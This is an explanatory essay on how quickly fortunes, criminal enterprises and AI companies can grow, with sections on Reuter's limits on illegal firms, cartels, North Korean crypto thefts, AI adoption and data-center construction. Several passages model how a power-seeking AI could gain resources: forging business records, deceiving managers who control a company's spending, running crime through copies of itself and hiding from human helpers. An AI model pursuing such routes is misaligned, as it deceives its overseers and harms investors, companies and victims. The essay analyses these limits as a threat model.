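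The Economist also ranked these people by power, based on their wealth, their control over their companies, and those companies' revenue, employment and market value. Ford came first. He employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925, and his family owned the whole company. Jeff Bezos came fourth and Musk eighth, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic finished in the bottom half. The Economist calls these its best estimates, since records of early fortunes are poor. The ranking came out before SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares. Counting employees probably understates the power of AI companies, which can do much with few workers.

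### Spending paper wealth

| Fortune | Time from start to peak | Peak on paper | Later low | Cash known to have been available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | 4.5 years (first peak) | $96 billion | $17 billion, 21 months later | About $1 billion in traceable tokens, plus unknown profits |
| Bankman-Fried | Under 3 years | About $26 billion | Almost nothing, by November 2022 | $2.2 billion, much of it customers' money |
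| One Anthropic founder | Under 6 years (latest value) | About $28 billion | None yet | $0.28 billion |
| Musk | 24 years | $1,320 billion | $684 billion, 7 weeks later | Nearly $40 billion from Tesla shares in 2021–22 |

A very rich person can raise tens of billions of dollars in about a year by selling shares, as Musk did with Tesla. He used much of the money to buy Twitter. Tesla's share price fell by roughly two-thirds over the same period, though rising interest rates also contributed. Owners can instead borrow against their shares, but lenders lend only part of the shares' value and want their money back when the price falls, as happened to Situational Awareness in July 2026.

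Companies can use a high share price more easily than founders can, because they can sell new shares for cash or pay with shares. Facebook paid for most of its $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 with shares. By Cameron's figures, Anthropic's employees held options and other share awards worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price, so the company covered a good part of their pay without spending cash.

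Anthropic has raised far more money than it has used. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The November sale raised another $79 billion. This money helps persuade suppliers that Anthropic can pay for the about $800 billion of computing it has promised to buy.

### What an AI would need

An AI that wanted to get rich this way would need a person or company to hold the shares for it, because no country's law lets an AI own property. That holder could keep the money. Cryptocurrency weakens this limit, since whoever knows the secret key to an account controls it. Bitcoin's inventor, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, probably holds about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth well over $100 billion in October 2025. Nobody has proved who Nakamoto is, and the coins have hardly moved since the early days. A large sale would alarm other holders and push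 down the price, so most of that value could not be turned into cash.

People will also buy an asset because an AI recommends it. In 2024 Truth Terminal, an AI account on X run by the researcher Andy Ayrey, promoted GOAT, a joke token created by a stranger. Buyers pushed the token's total value above $1 billion in about five weeks, and it later lost more than 90% of that value. No firm in the earlier sections grew so fast, but Truth Terminal owned only a small share of the tokens, and Ayrey controlled the wallet that held that share.

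To raise tens of billions, a company needs a record that investors can check, such as years of accounts, customers who will confirm that they pay, and named people whom a court can punish. An AI could earn such a record by running a real business, but only as fast as the business grew. It could also fake the record, as FTX did for three years, and a capable AI might forge documents more consistently than Bankman-Fried's staff did. But FTX raised less than a hundredth of what Anthropic has, and it collapsed nine days after CoinDesk's article. An AI hiding behind a company would face the same danger of a run if investors found out that it was in charge. It would have to turn its paper wealth into computers or other useful assets before that happened, and keep them afterwards.

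An AI that already works inside a rich company may have an easier option. Anthropic had roughly $200 billion in cash after the share sale, more than most of the founders in this section could have raised by selling shares. An AI that could steer such a company's spending could use that money without owning shares or winning over investors, but it would have to influence or deceive the managers who approve the spending.

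## Criminal enterprises

Most illegal firms are small and short-lived, for reasons the economist Peter Reuter explained in his 1983 book *Disorganized Crime*. A few criminal groups have grown fast, however, and crime has some advantages that could help an edge compound faster than it would in legal business. A criminal group doesn't have to win over investors, and it can take things that their owners won't sell. Illegal trade can also be very profitable, because the law scares off competitors who would otherwise push prices down.

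### Why illegal firms tend to stay small

In the mid-1970s, Reuter and a colleague, Jonathan Rubinstein, studied bookmaking, loan-sharking and illegal lotteries in New York. They found many small, often short-lived firms that mostly competed with one another, although officials generally believed that the Mafia controlled such businesses. One group of bookmakers had tried to fix prices but failed because it couldn't find and coerce all its rivals. Reuter restated his explanation in 1985 in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets*.

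An illegal firm can't use the courts to enforce its deals. A dealer whose heroin never arrives can only threaten the supplier or find another one, so large deals between strangers are very risky.

Every employee of a criminal enterprise is a possible witness against it. Employees know that police usually offer leniency to a junior member who informs on a senior one. An employer can pay extra for loyalty, which is expensive; hire relatives, who are few; or frighten the staff, who then want more money because the boss might punish the wrong person. Reuter concluded that illegal firms keep their work groups small and so lose the savings that come with size.

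A simple formula shows how quickly the danger grows. If each of n people who could expose a firm has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, a firm with 10 such people has an 82% chance of getting through the year. The chance falls to 13% with 100 people and to about two in a billion with 1,000. Real groups do better because most members know little and many are afraid to talk. Even so, hundreds of Italian mafiosi have changed sides and testified, according to Reuter and Tonry (2020).

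Arrests and unreliable staff make training a poor investment, which worsens the shortage of experienced managers that Edith Penrose described. Reuter tells of an undercover policeman who rose very quickly in an illegal lottery and said he stood out because he turned up on time.

Reuter thought the lack of outside capital was possibly the most important limit on the growth of illegal firms. Lenders want audited accounts, but written records can convict the owner, and an auditor who worked for several illegal firms would make an ideal informant. A lender also can't ask a court to seize the borrower's property. Since careful criminals can't prove that they are careful, lenders charge everybody for the risk of lending to reckless ones, and the careful ones stop borrowing. An illegal firm therefore has to fund its growth from its own profits, and it has to grow within one career, because a business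 that depends on its founder's contacts and reputation is hard to sell or pass on.

Reuter allowed for an exception in heroin importing, where one successful deal could double a dealer's capital, so a shortage of credit hardly mattered. Ten such deals would turn $10,000 into about $10 million. But if each deal carried a 10% risk of losing everything, only 35% of dealers would complete all ten, and at a 20% risk only 11% would.

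Reuter claimed that illegality makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, but he accepted that illegal monopolies were possible. He cited bookmaking in Miami around 1950, where one group combined police protection with control of the wire service that carried racing results. Where several police forces operate independently, a bribe to one buys less protection, and a large firm attracts attention from the others. A firm can avoid many of these limits by passing as legal, as FTX did.

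### The accounts of a drug-selling gang

In 2000, the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh published a study of four years of monthly accounts from a gang that sold crack cocaine in an American city. Reuter expected criminals to avoid keeping such records. The gang's revenue rose from about $18,500 a month in the first year to about $68,000 in the fourth, doubling roughly every 19 months. Much of the late growth came from seizing a rival gang's territory.

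Even in its best year, the gang took in less than $1 million. The leader earned between about $50,000 and $130,000 a year, while the lowest-ranking sellers made roughly the minimum wage or less. Over the four years, a member had about a one-in-four chance of being killed. Levitt and Venkatesh suggest that the sellers accepted these terms partly because they hoped to become leaders. This kept labor cheap, and the gang's growth depended more on territory than on labor. It could gain territory only by fighting, which frightened customers away.

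The Jalisco cartel, a much larger organization, seems to pay its lowest-level workers similarly little. Its head, Nemesio Oseguera, died as a result of a Mexican military operation in February 2026. AS/COA, an organization that covers the Americas, reports that officials allegedly found logs in his cabin showing wages as low as $140 a week. Entry-level cartel jobs still pay at least 50% more than Mexico's minimum wage.

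### Recruitment and losses in Mexico's cartels

No cartel publishes its membership, so researchers have to infer it from deaths and arrests. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, a study that appeared in *Science*, modeled 150 cartels. If cartel i has Cᵢ members and all the cartels together have C, its membership changes at the rate

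dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ·Σ SᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ − ωCᵢ²

The first term is recruitment, which is proportional to the cartel's size. The second is arrests, the third is deaths in fights with each rival j, and the last is members who drop out as the cartel gets harder to hold together. Sᵢⱼ measures how strongly two cartels are in conflict.

The total number of arrests in this equation, η, doesn't depend on how many members there are, so each member's risk of arrest falls as the cartels grow. But each member's risk of being killed rises, because deaths quadruple if every cartel doubles in size, so fighting eventually stops growth even if the police don't. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues found that rival cartels already held back growth more than the state did.

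By one estimate, cartel membership rose from 115,000 in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022, a rate of 4.3% a year, which implies a doubling time of more than 16 years. In 2021 the cartels recruited about 19,300 people and lost 6,500 in conflicts and 5,700 to arrest. In simulations up to 2027, membership still rose by 6% when arrests doubled, but fell by 11% when recruitment halved.

According to the abstract of the published version on the Complexity Science Hub's website, the cartels must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. That seems too high, because the cartels were growing while recruiting 19,300 people a year, or about 370 a week. Replacing the 12,200 people they lost would take only about 235 recruits a week.

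The estimates of total size are also shaky. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, points out that the model relies on guesses that 10% of violent deaths and disappearances and 5% of imprisonments involve cartel members. The starting figure of 115,000 is also a guess. Stable losses are consistent with either 100,000 members and 1% recruitment or 50,000 members and 2% recruitment. The doubling time of 16 years is therefore very uncertain. The need for constant recruitment is better supported, because any group that loses thousands of people a year must replace them to stay the same size.

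### Four criminal careers

The table compares four well-known enterprises. The incomes are not strictly comparable, because they include sales, ransoms and stolen property.

| Enterprise | Start | Peak income | Time to peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín cartel | By 1978 | Unknown, probably billions of dollars a year in sales | About 8 years | December 1993 |
| Silk Road | Early 2011 | About $90 million a year in sales, of which the site kept roughly 6% | Over 2.5 years | October 2013 |
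| Conti | 2020 | Most of the $150 million or more it collected by January 2022 | Under 2 years | May 2022 |
| North Korea's state hackers | 2016 or earlier | About $7 billion stolen in 2026, much of it since frozen | About 10 years | Still active |

According to a popular legend, the Medellín cartel, a group of Colombian cocaine traffickers that included Pablo Escobar, earned $420 million a week, or about $22 billion a year. A US indictment reported by Time in 1986 accused its leaders of smuggling at least 58 tons of cocaine since 1978. At around $40,000 a kilo, roughly the American wholesale price in the mid-1980s, this would have sold for a little over $2 billion in total, or less than $300 million a year. Prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove, so the true figure was probably much higher. But earning $22 billion a year at that price would have required selling about 550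 tons annually, which is within the range that US officials later estimated for all the Colombian cartels combined.

The indictment also accused the leaders of plotting to murder Barry Seal, a smuggler who had turned informant and was due to be the main witness against them. The DEA (2021), the American drug enforcement agency, dates the peak of the cartel's power to the mid-1980s. The cartel's violence against officials and journalists helped it grow, but also gave the state strong reasons to destroy it. After Escobar escaped from prison, the Colombian police hunted him for 17 months and killed him in December 1993. The DEA (2026) attributes the cartel's decline to his death and to the surrender and arrest of the Ochoa brothers, who also led it. The rival Cali traffickers, who posed as legitimate businessmen, outlasted him by a couple of years.

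Silk Road was a website where independent dealers sold drugs for bitcoin. Buyers and dealers couldn't enforce their deals in court, but customer reviews and payments that the site held until delivery gave them some of the same protection. Nicolas Christin, a computer scientist, measured sales of about $14 million a year in the first half of 2012. Judith Aldridge and David Décary-Hétu, who study illicit markets, estimated them at about $90 million a year in September 2013. That implies sales doubled every six months, faster than Google's in 2003 but from a tiny base.

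In its original complaint, the FBI valued Silk Road's sales at $1.2 billion, based on the price of bitcoin when the site closed. At trial, prosecutors used the price at the time of each sale and arrived at about $214 million. The site earned only $13 million in commissions. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, had kept a journal and chat logs on his laptop, and prosecutors used them to convict him. He received a life sentence in 2015 and a presidential pardon in 2025. Silk Road was still growing when the FBI shut it down, so its record doesn't show how large it could have become.

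Conti was a Russian-speaking group that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It appeared in 2020, and the FBI estimated that by January 2022 it had attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected over $150 million. The AI company Anthropic took in more than that in the last quarter of 2024 alone. Conti was large for a hacking group, with dozens of salaried staff. In February 2022 it declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and somebody published tens of thousands of its internal chat messages. The group closed in May, and many of its members took their skills to other groups.

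North Korea's hackers don't face most of the limits that Reuter described, because they work for a government. It can enforce agreements, keep records, train people for years and replace leaders without ending the business, and its police won't arrest them. US prosecutors blamed North Korean hackers for the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Suspected North Korean thefts of cryptocurrency from 2021 through 2026 came to more than $13 billion (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). No other group in the table lasted as long or took as much, except perhaps the Medellín cartel.

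### Two record thefts

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In October 2026, they stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The record rose 4.5-fold in 20 months, so if the thefts were part of a steady trend, it would be doubling about every nine months.

Two record thefts, however, are too few to show a trend, and they account for roughly three-fifths of the $13 billion. If the money from Bybit had paid for faster growth, the smaller thefts should have grown too. Without the largest theft in each year, analysts' estimates come to roughly $1.1 billion in 2022, $1 billion in 2024 and $0.6 billion in 2025. For 2026, the two other large thefts that Greig lists, from KelpDAO and Bitget, add up to about $0.7 billion. These totals show no sign of compounding. Greig also reports that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021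 to $185 million in 2026, but the Binance theft probably explains most of that increase.

When a few thefts are much larger than the rest, a group that keeps stealing can keep breaking its own record for the largest theft without reinvesting anything or getting better at stealing. Suppose the chance that a theft exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so that thefts of over $1 billion are a tenth as common as thefts of over $100 million. The largest of 200 thefts will then typically be about twice as large as the largest of 100.

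The government also has other uses for the money. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports repeated warnings from US agencies that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funds for the country's weapons and military programs. Outsiders can't see the budget, and some of the Bybit money may have gone into training and equipping hackers. But a hacking team costs very little compared with $1.4 billion, so money was probably not the binding limit. Skilled people and suitable targets are scarcer, and few targets could yield several times as much as the Binance theft.

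The thieves also didn't keep the full $6.3 billion. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, reports that the money began to leave at about 4:20 p.m. and that companies had started to freeze it by 5:14. Greig describes a joint response by the FBI, the Secret Service, the tax authorities and private firms, though several platforms said they could not block transactions. By November 22, $2.85 billion was frozen and another $2.35 billion was still in accounts linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). That leaves about $1.1 billion, or 17%, that the thieves had moved beyond those accounts, before any losses in turning it into cash.

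Even $1.1 billion is a large sum for a few weeks' work, and the full theft equaled roughly a fifth of North Korea's annual economic output. A single large theft can therefore give an actor resources that would take years to build up through trade. But there is no public evidence that North Korea has reinvested much of the proceeds in further thefts.

### Has AI changed the scale of cybercrime?

The Binance theft is weak evidence that AI makes crime more profitable. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, told reporters that the stolen money moved "on autopilot", with a transfer to a new account every 25 seconds. Greig reports that Robinson thought ordinary automation under human oversight was a more likely explanation than an AI agent. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that the only new thing about the theft was that the victim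 had AI, and that most of the theft didn't require AI. North Korea had already stolen very large sums before AI agents became good at hacking.

AI has allowed some criminals to work with fewer accomplices, which also leaves fewer possible witnesses. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one user had used its coding agent to extort money from at least 17 organizations, work that would normally take a team.

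Ransomware attacks can increase while the money they bring in falls. Industry estimates published in early 2026 put ransomware payments in 2025 at about $820 million, down 8% from the year before, while the number of victims attackers claimed rose by about half. The average payment per claimed victim therefore fell by nearly 40%. More victims refused to pay, and attackers turned to smaller organizations. AI probably contributed to the rise in attacks, but these figures can't separate its effect from other causes.

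The payment figures also end in 2025, before AI agents became much more capable during 2026. A criminal's income is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of victims who pay, and the average payment. Cheap AI labor raises the number of attacks first. More skillful AI could also raise the share that succeed, but the 2025 figures don't show by how much. Defenders have AI too, but many organizations are slow to fix known weaknesses, so attackers may benefit more from it for some time.

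### Reuter's limits and a criminal AI

Reuter's problem with witnesses would be much smaller for an AI that used copies of itself as staff. The formula (1 − q)ⁿ assumes that each person decides independently whether to inform. Copies of one AI would tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so the risk from a thousand copies would be closer to the risk from one witness than from a thousand. With a q of 2%, the chance that no copy informs during the year would be close to 98%, compared with almost zero for a thousand independent people.

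The similarity between copies could also work against the AI. An argument or situation that led one copy to report the crime would probably affect the others in the same way. Police who captured a copy could question it thousands of times, starting from the same state each time. An AI working for human criminals might not be loyal to them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes alerted outsiders to apparent fraud in tests where it had access to email and was told to act boldly.

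Copies of an AI don't need wages, promises of promotion or protection from prison, but they do need computers. If the AI rents them, the company that owns them may keep records and can cut it off. If it steals computing power, it avoids paying, but the owners may notice. Records would therefore still be dangerous to the AI, and other people would hold some of them.

The risk of losing everything would matter less to an AI that kept copies in several places. In the heroin example with a 20% risk per deal, only 11% of dealers complete ten deals in a row, and the others may go to prison or die. An AI that could start again with $10,000 after each loss would need about 42 deals on average to complete ten in a row, which would take less than a year at one deal a week. This calculation unrealistically assumes that the police learn nothing from each failure and that the market can absorb ever larger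 deals. Even so, the ability to restart would remove one of the main reasons criminal careers are short.

An AI could trust its own copies without a court to enforce their agreements. It would still need people for work such as opening bank accounts, receiving goods, and installing or repairing machines. These people could cheat it or inform on it, and the number who knew about it would rise as it bought more. It could hide its identity from them, as many online criminals already do, or pay them well, but it would then have the same trouble with loyalty as Reuter's employers. Honest suppliers would be more reliable, but they would need to believe they were dealing with a legal business.

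Lenders would also have little reason to fund a criminal AI, so it would have to fund its growth from profits or thefts. Its costs might be low enough that this would hardly slow it at first. The gang, Silk Road and Conti all stayed far too small to buy much computing by today's standards. Conti's $150 million is about 0.02% of the roughly $800 billion of computing that Anthropic has promised to buy. A theft on the scale of Binance would pay for far more, but few companies sell large amounts of computing, and investigators could easily warn them.

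Exposure would probably be more dangerous for an AI than for an ordinary thief. Companies that normally compete with one another responded to the Binance theft within an hour, although it threatened only money. Governments would have stronger reasons to cooperate against an AI that was stealing to gain power. North Korea's hackers survive such responses because their country shelters them. A government might also shelter a criminal AI, but it would then control the computers that the AI ran on.

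## Customers, suppliers and construction

A firm with good managers and plenty of money still has to wait for customers to buy and for suppliers to build what it orders. The firm's own skill doesn't directly remove these waits, because they depend on other people's decisions and on physical work. For example, an AI company's customers have to learn to use AI, and its models run in data centers that can take years to build.

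### Why buyers take time

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published what became the standard model of how a new product spreads. If M people will eventually buy it and N have bought it so far, then

dN/dt = (p + q·N/M)·(M − N)

Each year, a fraction p of the remaining potential buyers buy the product for their own reasons, and a further fraction q·N/M buy it because others have, where N is the number who have already bought and M is the number who eventually will. The total number of buyers follows an S-curve, because at first there are few buyers to copy and at the end few people are left to buy. A 1990 review of more than 200 estimates found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At those values, half of the eventual buyers have bought after about six and a half years.

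Businesses have extra reasons to wait. A hospital that buys software to read scans has to test it on its own patients, learn what mistakes it makes, settle who is liable for them and train its staff. The largest gains often come later still, when the buyer reorganizes its work.

American factories took decades to switch to electric power. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. It took about 20 more years for their share to pass half.

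### Users and paying customers

Mauboussin and Callahan report that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine months, Instagram 28 months, Facebook four and a half years, mobile phones 16 years and the telephone 75 years.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) say they think such comparisons are misleading, because a social network is of little use until other people join, while ChatGPT was useful to its first user. Users in the first two months are also mostly curious people who will try anything widely discussed. Threads, a social network launched by Instagram's owner, started at least as fast and then disappointed. By their account, ChatGPT took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users.

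That slowdown was temporary. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in October, a doubling in about eight months.

Most of these people pay nothing. OpenAI's run-rate revenue of $1 billion in 2023 came to about $10 a year for each of its roughly 100 million weekly users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. OpenAI and Anthropic then had combined run-rate revenue of about $30 billion from customers of all kinds worldwide. Free users also use computing power, so a product can spread very quickly without giving its maker much to reinvest.

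### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor make a wider argument in their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan's slides for the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt.

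Turning a method into a product takes time because a model that usually completes a task may still fail too often to sell. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay examining their argument, adds that the tasks easiest to test tend to be the least like real professional work. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan also argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on the road to make the cars safe, but couldn't put many on the road until they were safe.

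Better AI doesn't automatically remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow economic change even if AI improves very quickly or improves itself. They concede, however, that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

Their evidence is how little people used AI. Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, labor productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

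### Business use in 2025 and 2026

Business use has grown considerably since then. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures aren't comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that use on the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six surveys rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

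If use among all businesses kept growing along an S-curve at the same rate, it would reach half of them around the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033. That is much faster than factory electrification, but slow compared with a company that doubles every few months.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for AI in September 2026, but its customers may not be typical. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

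A firm can also count as a user while using AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 57% of the firms using AI around the end of 2025 used it in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey predates most of the growth in coding agents in 2026, so its finding on productivity may be out of date.

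Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while the share of businesses using AI rose by only about two-fifths over eleven months. An AI company can grow this fast while most businesses are still deciding whether to use AI, because a few eager customers spend enormous amounts and keep buying more. In July 2026 the top 1% of American businesses by AI spending spent a median of $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times as much as the typical company, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). That implies the typical company spent about $12 per employee.

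This growth can't continue for long without broader adoption. Spending of $7,400 per employee a month is about $89,000 a year, already comparable to a salary, and three more doublings would raise it above $700,000. Few firms could afford that unless AI greatly raised their output or replaced many of their staff.

Ramp's data show some signs of slower growth. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending rose by only 1.65% in October, a rate at which it would take three and a half years to double. Anthropic's run-rate rose 14% in the same month, so the two figures may reflect different customers, and one month is little to go on. Stevens (2026) finds in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business use of AI still drops sharply at weekends. Agents that worked without supervision wouldn't need to stop at weekends, so people's working hours probably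 still limit how much AI a business can use.

The 2026 evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that ordinary firms change slowly. But companies that sell AI can get very large before the typical firm has changed much, so the argument isn't a good basis for predicting that those companies will grow slowly.

### How often large projects go to plan

A firm that sells all it can produce has to expand its capacity. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, collected records of 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. Mauboussin and Callahan report that 47.9% of the projects met their budgets, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

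These figures compare each project with its own plan, so they measure overoptimism as well as slow work. A builder who sets a late enough deadline can be slow and still finish on time. Delays also become more likely when more things have to go right. If a project needs 20 deliveries, permits and installations, each with an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all 20 are on time is 12%.

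Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner advise planners to "think slow, act fast" by solving problems on paper, where changes are cheap, and then building quickly. They also favor modular designs, in which builders repeat a small unit many times and get better at it. In Flyvbjerg's data, solar farms ran over budget by about 1% on average and nuclear power plants by about 120%. Data centers contain many nearly identical rows of machines, which should help, but each site also needs its own land, permits and power supply.

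### American aircraft production, 1940–44

The industrial expansion of the United States during the Second World War was one of the fastest on record. The figures below are for military aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft built | Doubling time since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | about 6,000 | |
| 1941 | about 19,000 | 7 months |
| 1942 | about 48,000 | 9 months |
| 1943 | about 86,000 | 14 months |
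| 1944 | about 96,000 | over 6 years |

Output grew 16-fold in four years, doubling about once a year on average. Counting planes exaggerates the final slowdown, because planes were getting heavier and total output by weight rose by nearly half in 1944. The military also needed fewer additional planes by then.

The government removed several limits that ordinary firms face. It promised to buy the planes, paid for most of the new factories and decided who got scarce materials such as aluminum. In February 1942 it stopped civilian car production, which freed factories, machine tools and experienced managers for war work. About 15% of the workforce had been unemployed in 1940, so manufacturers also had many people to hire.

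Manufacturers improved with practice too. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that each doubling of the total number of planes built reduced the labor needed per plane by about 20%. At that rate, the thousandth plane of a given type takes about a ninth as much labor as the first.

New factories took years to reach full speed. Ford began building its huge Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941. The plant completed only a few dozen bombers in 1942 and didn't reach one an hour until 1944.

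### Anthropic's supply of computing power

Anthropic's revenue has doubled more than three times as fast as wartime aircraft production did, but its spending on computing grew more slowly than its revenue. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter article on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew about 31-fold over that period, so computing costs grew about sixfold, doubling roughly every six months. Much of the early spending presumably went on training models, a cost that doesn't rise with each new customer. Spending per dollar of revenue can't keep falling this fast, because serving each customer also takes computing power.

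In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to rent extra computing capacity at short notice. According to Nolan, it reported an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multiyear deals. Rijo puts the cost of the short-term computing at about $5 billion. The loss also includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit. The effect of expensive computing is clearer in its adjusted profit margin, which excludes those charges and fell from 19% to 15%.

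Buying ahead is cheaper but requires a good forecast. If new capacity takes L months to arrive and demand doubles every T months, the firm will need

2^(L/T)

times its present capacity when the order arrives. With a two-year wait and demand that doubles every six months, that is 16 times. If growth slows to one doubling a year, the firm will need only four times its present capacity, and three-quarters of what it planned for will sit idle.

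Anthropic has nevertheless committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to its amended filing. Its first prospectus listed about $800 billion of computing commitments, including $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's AI chips through Broadcom and $115 billion for Google's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the $895.4 billion total. That total alone equals about eleven years of revenue at October's run-rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for it.

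Suppliers have good reason to insist on such promises, because they too have to build before they can deliver, and the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s left many firms with unused networks and some bankrupt. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that AI companies also make large announcements to discourage competitors from building as much.

### Building times and local votes

The fastest-built large data center on record is probably the one Elon Musk's xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, but it used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines to generate power. Building from scratch usually takes longer. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest planned sites would take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle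 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, will need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia (2026). It was in planning by August 2025 and is due to open in 2028.

Supplying a building with electricity can take longer than constructing it. In 2025 some buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five years or more. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Chip supply is also slow to expand. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, and mass production began there in late 2024.

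Local opposition has become another obstacle. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In August, Levy (2026) wrote that the opposition was disrupting the plans of the world's richest companies (*Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

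Voters in Festus, Missouri, unseated council members who had approved a $6 billion data center. Ballotpedia lists a November 3 measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, that would require voter approval for projects costing more than $450 million on part of a General Motors site. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus there. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes in Monterey Park and Festus don't show how the whole country would vote, since data centers become an election issue mainly where opposition is already strong. Developers can also move to other towns, but suitable sites with enough power are limited, and starting again takes time.

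### What better planning and persuasion could shorten

An AI that was very good at persuasion could speed up early sales. In the Bass model, p is the rate at which people buy without being influenced by earlier buyers. If p rises tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3, half of the eventual buyers buy within two years instead of six and a half. An AI could also do much of the buyer's work, such as converting old records, rewriting software and training staff.

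Trust is harder to speed up. By the 3/N rule, showing that a product fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Copies of an AI could complete 3,000 short programming tasks in a day, but if the product approves five-year loans, some failures won't appear for years, however many trials run at once. An AI company can avoid part of this wait by choosing customers whose results appear quickly, or by using its AI in its own business.

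Better planning could also save a lot of time in construction. Suppose a data center needs 10 months of design and applications, then a 14-month wait for electrical equipment, then 12 months of building. Instant planning would cut the total from 36 months to 26. If the builder also ordered the equipment on the first day and built while waiting for it, the total would fall to about 14. The AI couldn't go below 14 months unless it found a faster supplier or a design that needed different equipment. If every buyer ordered earlier, the wait would get longer until suppliers built more factories.

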